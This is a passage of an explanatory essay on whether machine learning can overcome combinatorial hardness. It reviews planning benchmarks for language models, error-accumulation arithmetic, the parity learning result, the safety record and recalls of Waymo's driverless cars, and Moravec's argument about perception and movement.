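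Such results describe the worst problems in a family, so a method could still be fast on nearly every problem people meet in practice. Bylander also found easy families, and a slightly modified Blocks World belongs to one of them. Businesses seem to face mostly problems from easy families, or from hard ones where a decent answer is enough. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, give the example of UPS, which delivered more than 20 million packages a day in 2024, although planning is intractable in theory.

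Bylander argued that intelligence cannot consist in solving intractable problems, because "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations". People who cite computational hardness against machine learning tend to leave this conclusion out.

### How errors accumulate

If mistakes are independent and a single one ruins the plan, a system that gets each step right with probability p completes an n-step plan with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it completes a 1,000-step plan about 37% of the time and a 10,000-step plan almost never. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this calculation in 2023 to argue that programs that write one word at a time can't be made reliable over long answers.

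The formula is less discouraging about progress than about any fixed system. The length at which the system succeeds half the time is

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

or roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. An error rate of one in a thousand gives 693 steps, and halving the error rate doubles that. In speech and image recognition, about ten times the data halved the error. If a planner improved at the same rate, which nobody has shown, tenfold data would double the length of the plans it could manage. That is expensive but much better than three extra steps for a thousandfold increase.

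Mistakes are also rarely independent and fatal in the way the formula assumes. If a system notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, an error rate of 0.1% becomes 0.01%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Reasoning models often go back and correct their work, because their training rewards the final answer regardless of the steps that led to it. This only works for mistakes that the system can detect and reverse, such as a bad line in a proof, and not for ones like a robot dropping and breaking a glass.

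Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave language models a plan and all the information needed to carry it out. The models made mistakes more often once the text they were working from contained earlier mistakes. Making models larger did not fix this, but a new kind of training, which taught models to reason before each answer, largely did.

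Redundancy can reduce errors even when the model itself stays the same. Suppose that several copies of a model vote on each step and the system accepts an answer once it leads by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, the wrong answer wins with a probability of

1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ)

when there are only two candidates and the votes are independent. With p at 99% and k at 3, this is about one in a million. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used such a scheme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly. The researchers had told each copy which strategy to follow, so the result shows reliable execution and says little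 about finding a plan. Voting also fails when every copy tends to make the same mistake.

### Parity, or learning from answers alone

Learning theory has a precise version of the claim that some tasks give a learner no sign of progress. In one example, the learner is given many strings of 40 bits, each with an answer. A hidden rule picks out some of the positions, and the answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The learner has to work out the rule from the strings and their answers. There are 2⁴⁰ possible selections of positions, or about a trillion.

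The rule is short, but a nearly correct guess earns nothing. If the learner has found every relevant position except one, its answers on random strings are right exactly half the time, the same as tossing a coin. Neural networks learn by following a gradient, which is the direction of adjustment that reduces the error fastest, and here the gradient carries almost no information. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah made this exact in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). They considered how much the gradient would vary if one hidden rule replaced another, and proved that

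variance of the gradient ≤ G² ÷ (number of possible rules)

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its parameters. With a trillion rules, the part of the gradient that depends on the right one is typically about a millionth of G, too little to stand out from the noise of a normal training run. A larger network doesn't help, since the bound depends on the number of rules.

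The task becomes much easier to learn when each example also shows intermediate steps, starting with the parity of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on up to the answer. The first step depends on just two positions, so the learner has only 780 possible pairs to consider. Each later step combines the previous result with one more bit. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) that gradient training can learn the task efficiently from such examples, though it can't from answers alone.

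Parity is an artificial task, and it is a barrier to only one way of learning. School algebra recovers the rule from somewhat more than 40 clean examples. Most real plans are also still useful when they are nearly right, since a delivery round with one bad detour still delivers the parcels. Even so, the result explains why a model could fail for years at long calculations and then improve suddenly. More answers of the same kind would never have been enough, and the model needed a different signal, which counts against the strict reading and supports the broad one. The result also suggests why reasoning models first need pretraining on text, which includes the intermediate steps people write out in textbooks and forum posts.

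### The evidence for a barrier, from 2022 to 2025

For about three years, the experiments seemed to support the combinatorial reply. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built PlanBench, a test that includes block-stacking problems with at most five blocks and 16 steps. GPT-4 solved about a third of these problems. When the team gave 50 people similar problems, 78% produced a valid plan.

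The team also tested a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which kept the same rules but changed the words, so that picking up a block became "attack" and unstacking it became "feast". GPT-4 then solved fewer than 5% of the problems. Renaming the actions shouldn't affect a program that reasons from the rules, so this was good evidence that GPT-4 was matching the problems to familiar text about blocks.

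Nouha Dziri, Yejin Choi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Faith and Fate* (2023), using multiplication, a logic puzzle and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and almost none with five digits. The team then trained GPT-3 on many worked examples, after which it solved nearly all problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. They argued that the models had memorised fragments of calculations and joined them, so errors compounded as the calculations grew.

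The weakness was real in those models, but the multiplication result depended on how the training presented the steps. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber first trained GPT-2 Small, a model about a thousandth the size of GPT-3, on multiplications with every step written out. They then removed the steps a few at a time. By the end, the model could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps, while ordinary training on answers alone failed beyond four digits.

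*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported mixed results for OpenAI's o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of problems with 6 to 20 blocks that needed at least 20 steps. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 older competition problems in five domains. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 63.4%, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two problems. The models did worst at tidying a house and at bartending, where the robot can hold one object at a time and must empty and clean a glass before filling it.

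The best-known case for a barrier is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles, which involved the Tower of Hanoi, rearranging blocks, jumping pieces and crossing a river. The team made the first two harder by adding discs or blocks. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. As they neared that point, they also began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of their allowance left. When the instructions included the full solution method for the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same number of discs.

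Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Anthropic's Claude Opus. He pointed out that the river puzzles with six or more pairs of passengers and a boat for three have no solution, yet the scoring counted every model as having failed them. He also argued that the models had run out of space to write out the answer to a large Tower of Hanoi, which takes tens of thousands of moves, and he reported that models could write a short program that prints the moves. Lawsen later said he had meant the piece partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

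The objection about the river puzzles is decisive, but the one about the output limit explains only part of the result. The models could write about 64,000 tokens. If a move takes ten tokens, a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 13 discs, which needs 8,191 moves, does not fit. A puzzle with ten discs needs 1,023 moves and fits easily, yet the models were already failing there. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When given only river puzzles that had a solution, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi they still went wrong at around eight discs, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages.

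The number of possible situations can't explain these results, because the river puzzles with 100 pairs have vastly more of them than a Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. The Tower of Hanoi follows a simple repeating rule and is tedious rather than difficult, so the models probably failed on it because the answer is so long.

### A test with 360 new tasks

The early results were a weak basis for prediction because they used small problems and models that soon became obsolete. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much harder test and have since extended it to newer models. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that no model could have seen the solutions. The block tasks have up to 477 blocks.

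Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, the formal language that planning researchers use, along with two examples from other domains and a short list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan. A valid plan of any length counted. The baselines were three classical planners, which search systematically through possible actions using rules of thumb. Two of them had won tracks of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

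GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA, the classical planner that most earlier studies used for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
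| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (a lift carrying passengers) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary vehicles) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
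| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Several plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps for the lift. If errors were independent, a model with 99.9% accuracy per step would get a plan of that length right about 18% of the time, and it would need about 99.96% accuracy for an even chance. One long plan doesn't establish GPT-5's accuracy, but two years earlier GPT-4 had failed most of the time on 16-step plans, and the combinatorial reply had led people to expect a gain of only a few steps.

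In the last column, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, where Valmeekam's team had used misleading words. The change makes no difference to a classical planner. GPT-4.1 fell from 20 solved tasks to none, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93 and GPT-5 from 205 to 152, so these models relied on the meaning of the words. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of its 245. In its visible reasoning, it often recognised a disguised domain from its structure, for example identifying a puzzle about nameless objects on a grid as Sokoban. It did so in four of the eight domains, where it may have drawn on strategies it had read about. But it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the other four, so recognition can't account for its success.

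The test used new tasks from old domains, most of which people have written about for decades. It therefore shows that the best models can apply or rediscover a method on problems much larger than the usual textbook examples. It is weaker evidence that they can solve a kind of planning problem that nobody has described before.

Combinatorial difficulty is a poor predictor of which domains Gemini is weak in. Lift tasks can be solved by carrying the passengers one at a time, and all three classical planners solved every one, but Gemini failed on nine. It solved about half as many rover tasks as Scorpion Maidu. These two domains and Sokoban, where Gemini was also weak, have some of the longest plans in the set. LAMA's longest plans had 1,438 steps for the lift, 1,194 for the rovers and 860 for Sokoban, compared with 62 for painting floors and 21 for the spanners. Blocksworld is an exception.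 Its plans are long but Gemini scored well, perhaps because it usually took the easy route of unstacking everything first. The pattern suggests that the models fail more often because they lose track of a long plan than because they have trouble searching for one. Both problems may contribute in Sokoban, which is PSPACE-complete and where one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

The classical planners also have weaknesses. In the spanner domain, the agent walks down a one-way path and can't return for a tool it has left behind. A person sees at once that it should pick up every tool on the way. The estimates that guide many classical planners don't account for this kind of dead end, and LAMA solved only 15 of the 45 tasks, while GPT-5 and Gemini solved all of them.

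Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement mainly to training for problems that require reasoning. That is consistent with results on ARC puzzles and in mathematics, though better pretraining may also have contributed.

Language models need far more computing power than classical planners. A classical planner runs on one processor core and typically solves a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run, and Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks. If someone has already written the problem in PDDL, a classical planner is nearly always the sensible choice.

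No independent replication of the 360-task result seems to have appeared. *PlanningBench* (May 2026), a different test, also found the leading models strong but unreliable. It checks each plan against a list of requirements. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting met 92.35% of the requirements on average, but met all of them on only 63.17% of tasks. Its failed plans usually had a few critical errors, and even one can make a plan unusable.

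### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues left out finding shortest plans, where they think classical planners still have a decisive advantage. A classical planner can prove that its plan is the shortest if the problem is small enough for it to finish. A language model offers no such guarantee, and VAL can't provide one because it checks only whether a plan works.

A team at Google DeepMind has tested part of this. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro block tasks whose shortest length follows from a formula. In most of them the model had to dig a few target blocks out of separate towers and stack them up. If S is the number of target blocks, and dᵢ is the number of blocks on top of target i, the shortest plan has

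Σ 2dᵢ + 2(S − 1)

actions, counting each lift and each release separately.

| What grew from task to task | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the towers | 13 of 48 | 13 |
| Number of towers and target blocks | 14 of 43 | 9 |
| Height, towers and targets together | 16 of 33 | 16 |
| Number of towers, with two targets in each | 18 of 50 | 5 |

When Gemini found a valid plan for towers with at most one target, the plan was usually as short as possible, even in some cases that took more than 500 actions. The paper's main text gives a success rate of about 58% for two of these sets, but the detailed results in its appendix don't support that figure.

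Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini did far better than two classical planners and conclude that it can bypass exponential complexity. A short time limit weakens the comparison, since the classical planners had only 60 seconds per task, against 30 minutes in the test by Corrêa and colleagues. More importantly, each tower held at most one target, so the deadlocks that Gupta and Nau identified could not arise. Without those deadlocks, a simple method finds a shortest plan and a formula gives its length. With two targets in each tower, Gemini's valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Nobody has yet shown a language model finding shortest plans in large problems full of deadlocks, and if the experts are right about NP-hard problems, no system can do so reliably.

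The experiment is more informative about computation. When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length. A blind search would have needed far more computation for each added step. Gemini seems instead to have found the structure of the problem and then worked through the towers in turn, which is consistent with its visible reasoning. Beyond a certain plan length, however, its success rate dropped abruptly to nearly zero, and some of its answers had a handful of actions when the task needed hundreds.

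### What worst-case hardness rules out

The complexity theorems apply to people, classical planners and neural networks alike. If no fast method exists for some family of problems, none of them has one. A dispatcher at a delivery company finds a good set of routes for 200 vans rather than the shortest, and the company accepts that. A learned planner would only have to do as well to count as a cure. Hardness limits what any cure can achieve, but it gives no reason to think that learning will fall short of what people or older programs already manage.

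A defender of the reply can argue that classical planners and people reach their level by searching and reasoning, while a learned system only imitates. That describes GPT-4 fairly, judging by what happened when Valmeekam's team renamed the actions, but it describes Gemini 3.1 Pro badly. The reply is stronger as a criticism of the strict reading, because the improvement came after developers changed the training and let models write long intermediate reasoning.

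Models can also avoid accumulating errors by writing a planner instead of a plan. Chen and colleagues asked language models for a Python program that chooses the next action in a given domain, then ran it on tasks with up to several hundred objects. A wrapper around the program lets it choose only actions that the rules allow, so any plan it completes is valid. Within fixed limits on time and memory, these programs solved more competition tasks than the classical planners did. They were sometimes better when the model had seen only meaningless names. The model writes the program once per domain, so a longer plan doesn't give it more chances to make a mistake. This works only in domains with a method short enough to write down, which most of the competition domains seem to have.

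All of these tests give the solver a complete and correct description of its world. The PDDL file lists every object, every possible action and all its effects, and nothing changes unless the solver changes it. A delivery driver has to work without such a description, and may find that a road has closed, a customer is out or a parcel is too heavy for one person. Goebel and Zips, who work on planning for robots, note that classical planners also depend on exact models and work poorly when the real world differs from them. A language model might cope better with an incomplete description, because it was trained on so much text about how the world usually behaves, but a plan validator can't test that because it only checks whether a plan works in the world as described.

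## Self-driving cars

If the supervision reply is right, driving should be one of the first physical tasks that learning solves. People drive all day, and a car with sensors can record what the driver could see and what the driver did. The combinatorial reply applies less here, because a car only needs to plan a few seconds ahead and can revise that plan many times a second. Moravec's argument predicts that driving will be hard because it depends on sight and movement, although steering is physically much simpler than walking or grasping.

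### Forecasts and what happened

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated to reduce to rules. That year the best entrant in a desert race for robot cars, run by the US military's research agency, covered about 7 miles of a roughly 150-mile course. Five cars finished the following year's race, and optimistic predictions soon followed. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel by 2021. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

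Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022, and the million robotaxis Musk predicted did not appear. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars drove only 74,000 driverless miles there that year, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Waymo (2023) reported its first million driverless miles in February 2023, and the total had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. The company runs about 4,000 cars and sells more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Its cars have recently driven about 50 million miles a quarter, which is still less than 0.01% of American driving.

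Levy and Murnane were wrong about the left turn. The optimists correctly predicted that the problem would prove solvable, but their dates were years too early and their forecasts of scale were even further off.

### Why recognising objects was not enough

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and it discarded her earlier positions each time, so it did not recognize that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the employee who was supposed to supervise the car was looking at a phone.

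Even after correctly identifying a pedestrian, a self-driving car has to predict what she will do next. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step out, and her choice may depend on whether the car slows down. The car therefore has to allow for several possible futures and for its own influence on which of them happens. Image recognition doesn't pose this problem, because each image has one right answer and giving that answer doesn't change the image.

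Recorded driving also contains too few of the unusual situations that matter most, such as fallen trees or officers directing traffic by hand. Most of it shows cars going straight, so another thousand hours adds few new examples. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, which is normally the right thing to do after a collision.

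Driving also leaves far less room for error than translation. About one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, which is 12 billion seconds of driving at 30 miles an hour. Most mistakes do no harm because the driver has time to correct them, but an error rate like that of the best speech recognisers, about one word in twenty, would be far too high. People may also forgive machines less readily. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state road-safety officials complains that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. Teoh and colleagues note that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to shut down both programmes.

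### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose that deaths occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a developer needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives

n = −ln 0.05 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

With λ at one death per 100 million miles, n is about 300 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in 2016 the research institute RAND used the actual American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo's present fleet covers 300 million miles in about 18 months. But one death during the test raises the requirement from 300 million miles to about 474 million, and two raise it to 630 million. The calculation also assumes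 that the cars stay the same, but developers change the software all the time.

Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. If the cars kill 20% fewer people than human drivers do, the expected gap after n miles is 0.2λn deaths, and chance variation in the count is about √(0.8λn). For 95% confidence, the gap must be at least 1.645 times that variation, so

λn ≥ 1.645² × 0.8 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 54

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this takes about 5 billion miles, which matches RAND's figure. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters less here because the cars would have killed more than 40 people by then.

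A researcher posting to a mailing list in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* makes a different objection: nobody puts a car on the road without earlier evidence that it is safe, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that evidence. Safety studies mostly count events that are more common than deaths. By the same formula, about 740,000 miles without a crash would show that a car beats the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Fewer minor crashes probably mean fewer deaths, but they don't prove that there will be fewer.

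### Modules or one network

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Before opening a service, the company maps the streets in detail, including lanes, kerbs and signals. In the classic design, a perception module finds the objects around the car, a second module predicts where they will go, and a third plans the car's own path. The perception module borrows most directly from image recognition, and engineers train it on labelled pictures and laser scans. Lidar and the map supply facts that the network would otherwise have to infer from pixels. Engineers can check which module caused a mistake, but any information that one module leaves out is unavailable to the next.

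The alternative is a single network trained end to end, from camera images to driving. Dean Pomerleau built a small one at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989. Tesla has used this approach for city driving since 2024, with cameras and no lidar, and the British company Wayve also uses it. An end-to-end system applies the whole recipe behind the perception successes, with recorded images as the input and the human driver's actions as the correct output.

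Copying human drivers has a weakness that image recognition lacks. Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so recordings of them rarely show how to recover from drifting. A learner that makes a small mistake gets into a situation it has never seen and makes a bigger mistake. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale at Waymo reported that 30 million examples were not enough for plain imitation, even with a separate system handling perception. They improved the results by adding artificial swerves and collisions to the recordings and penalising bad outcomes. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), by Yiren Lu, Justin Fu and colleagues, added reinforcement learning in a simulator and reduced safety failures in the hardest situations by more than 38%. Both results favour the broad reading over the strict one.

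### Waymo's scaling laws

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studied how far scale helps with predicting traffic, using 447,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Given five seconds of history, a model had to predict the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once. The perception system supplied the position, speed and size of each object, along with the lanes and traffic lights, but no images. The model generated its predictions as a series of small movements, much as a language model generates words.

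The team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Prediction error fell as a power law in the computing power C used for training. The exponents they highlight describe how to spend a larger budget, unlike those of Hestness and colleagues, which describe how fast error falls:

best model size ∝ C^0.63

best number of examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computing power, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and learns from about 2.8 times as many examples. With the same computing power, it is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needs far more data. The smaller size helps a car, which has to run its model on board without delay.

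A curve that levels off above zero fitted the errors better than one that falls towards zero. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is due to the limited data, overlapping examples and simplified input, though it might instead reflect how unpredictable people are.

Several earlier studies had found that better prediction did not lead to better driving. To test this, the team briefly retrained the models to follow a route and let them drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. Ten times a second, a model sampled 128 possible paths, chose one that was close to the consensus and made progress, and followed it for a tenth of a second. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or covered much more or much less distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose, along a curve similar to the one for prediction error.

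Lower prediction error meant better driving, at least in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving itself. The test also can't show that a model drives better than a human, because it partly measures how closely the model resembles a human driver.

The study's most useful finding for the supervision reply may be that models can learn from watching other road users. Models that had never trained on the Waymo car's own path could still predict it, and ten miles of watching other road users helped as much as two or three miles of demonstration. All the recordings came from Waymo's own sensors, so other footage may help less. Baniodeh and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which an end-to-end system improved as a power law with up to 30,000 hours of data and gained a lot from extra examples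 of rare situations.

### The safety record

The best independent evidence on driverless services comes from a preprint, submitted to a journal, by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. During the study period, driverless operators had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read 736 crash reports from several companies and judged that in 78% of them, a reasonable person would not have called the police. They excluded those reports and compared Waymo's remaining driverless crashes with police records for human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

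Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more miles. Its researchers described the method in a peer-reviewed paper in 2025, with results for the first 56.7 million miles.

| Source and miles | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million, 2021–2024 | Worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
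| Teoh and colleagues, same miles | With an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million, to June 2026 | With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, same miles | With an airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo, same miles | With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The two estimates of injury reduction are closer to each other than the figures used to calculate them. Waymo's human benchmark is 2.5 times that of Teoh and colleagues, and five times as high in San Francisco (6.71 against 1.27). Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. It also counts more of its own minor injuries. Both sets of choices are defensible, but an 82% reduction depends on them.

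Critics cited by Infobae argue that the comparison favors Waymo because it sets new cars full of sensors against a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this objection by analyzing insurance claims from 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Waymo's injury figures are also lower because some of its cars drive empty. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes had nobody in them.

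Neither comparison settles whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Human drivers in the records that Teoh and colleagues used had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had only about one in 50 million miles, and a record of none over that distance is unremarkable. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The count of fatal crashes is no longer zero, but that doesn't mean a Waymo car was at fault. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him.

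David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The institute's finding covers only Waymo because other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage.

### The failures of 2025 and 2026

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, argues that totals like Waymo's can understate unusual cases, according to Infobae. Waymo's recalls, which are mostly software updates, show some of those cases.

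Waymo cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 violations in 2025, at least five of them after an update that was supposed to fix the problem. In one, a pupil was still in the road. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, but regulators opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the known violations had happened after the remedy.

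In April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down at a flooded road but did not stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The water swept it into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026) reports that the company's first response included keeping cars away from flood-prone areas during heavy rain.

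Freeway roadworks have been the most persistent problem. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven onto closed freeways at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the cars failed to recognise signs closing the ramps. Waymo suspended freeway trips and updated the software. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, after Waymo had tightened its restrictions. None of the 11 cases caused a collision. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

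Another recall concerned a car that correctly read a police officer's signal to stop, but did not keep obeying it after passing traffic hid the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with another vehicle.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Federal investigators are examining the case.

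Driverless cars also get help from people. In uncertain situations, a Waymo car can send a request to a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a path while the software keeps control. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that a backlog formed and cars blocked the streets. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received such help 2% to 4% of the time. Teoh and colleagues point out that federal crash data don't separate this kind of advice from remote steering. The safety record was therefore achieved with people on call, and no public figure shows how it would change without them.

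### How far driving is cured

Driving comes close to meeting the standard for a cure on the city streets that Waymo has chosen. Hundreds of thousands of people pay for rides each week, and serious crashes are rare. But the range of conditions is still narrow. The cities in Waymo's comparison get hardly any snow, and freeways are closed to the cars again. The failures with buses and roadworks fit the definition of brittleness well, because a human driver who can handle a city street can usually handle it with cones across one lane.

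Nobody has measured how much of the cars' success came from scale. Waymo's study shows that more data and computing power improve prediction, and probably planning. But the cars on the road also rely on lidar, prepared maps, remote workers and engineers who decide where the cars may go, and several urgent fixes added restrictions rather than improving the driving. These aids make the cars' record a poor test of learning alone, but they don't refute the broad reading, since a map of a junction is not a hand-written rule for crossing it.

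Restricted areas can't fully explain Waymo's advantage over human drivers, which has held up as the company expanded from one part of Phoenix to many cities. In Austin, where Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% above that of human drivers, based on only two crashes, Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 21 million miles. A camera-only system with no prepared maps would be a cleaner test. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car, but it has not published the mileage and crash data needed for a comparison like the one IIHS made.

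## Walking robots and Moravec's argument

Self-driving cars test only part of Moravec's argument, because they have to see like a driver but don't need legs or hands. Walking is a better test because animals have moved on legs for hundreds of millions of years, and a walking robot has to keep its balance while every step changes the forces on its body.

### What Moravec claimed

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was "difficult or impossible". He attributed the difference to evolution. The sensory and motor parts of the human brain contain about a billion years of experience of the world, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People therefore find seeing and walking easier than reasoning because they are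 much better at them.

The claim came from laboratory experience. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that by 1965 programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

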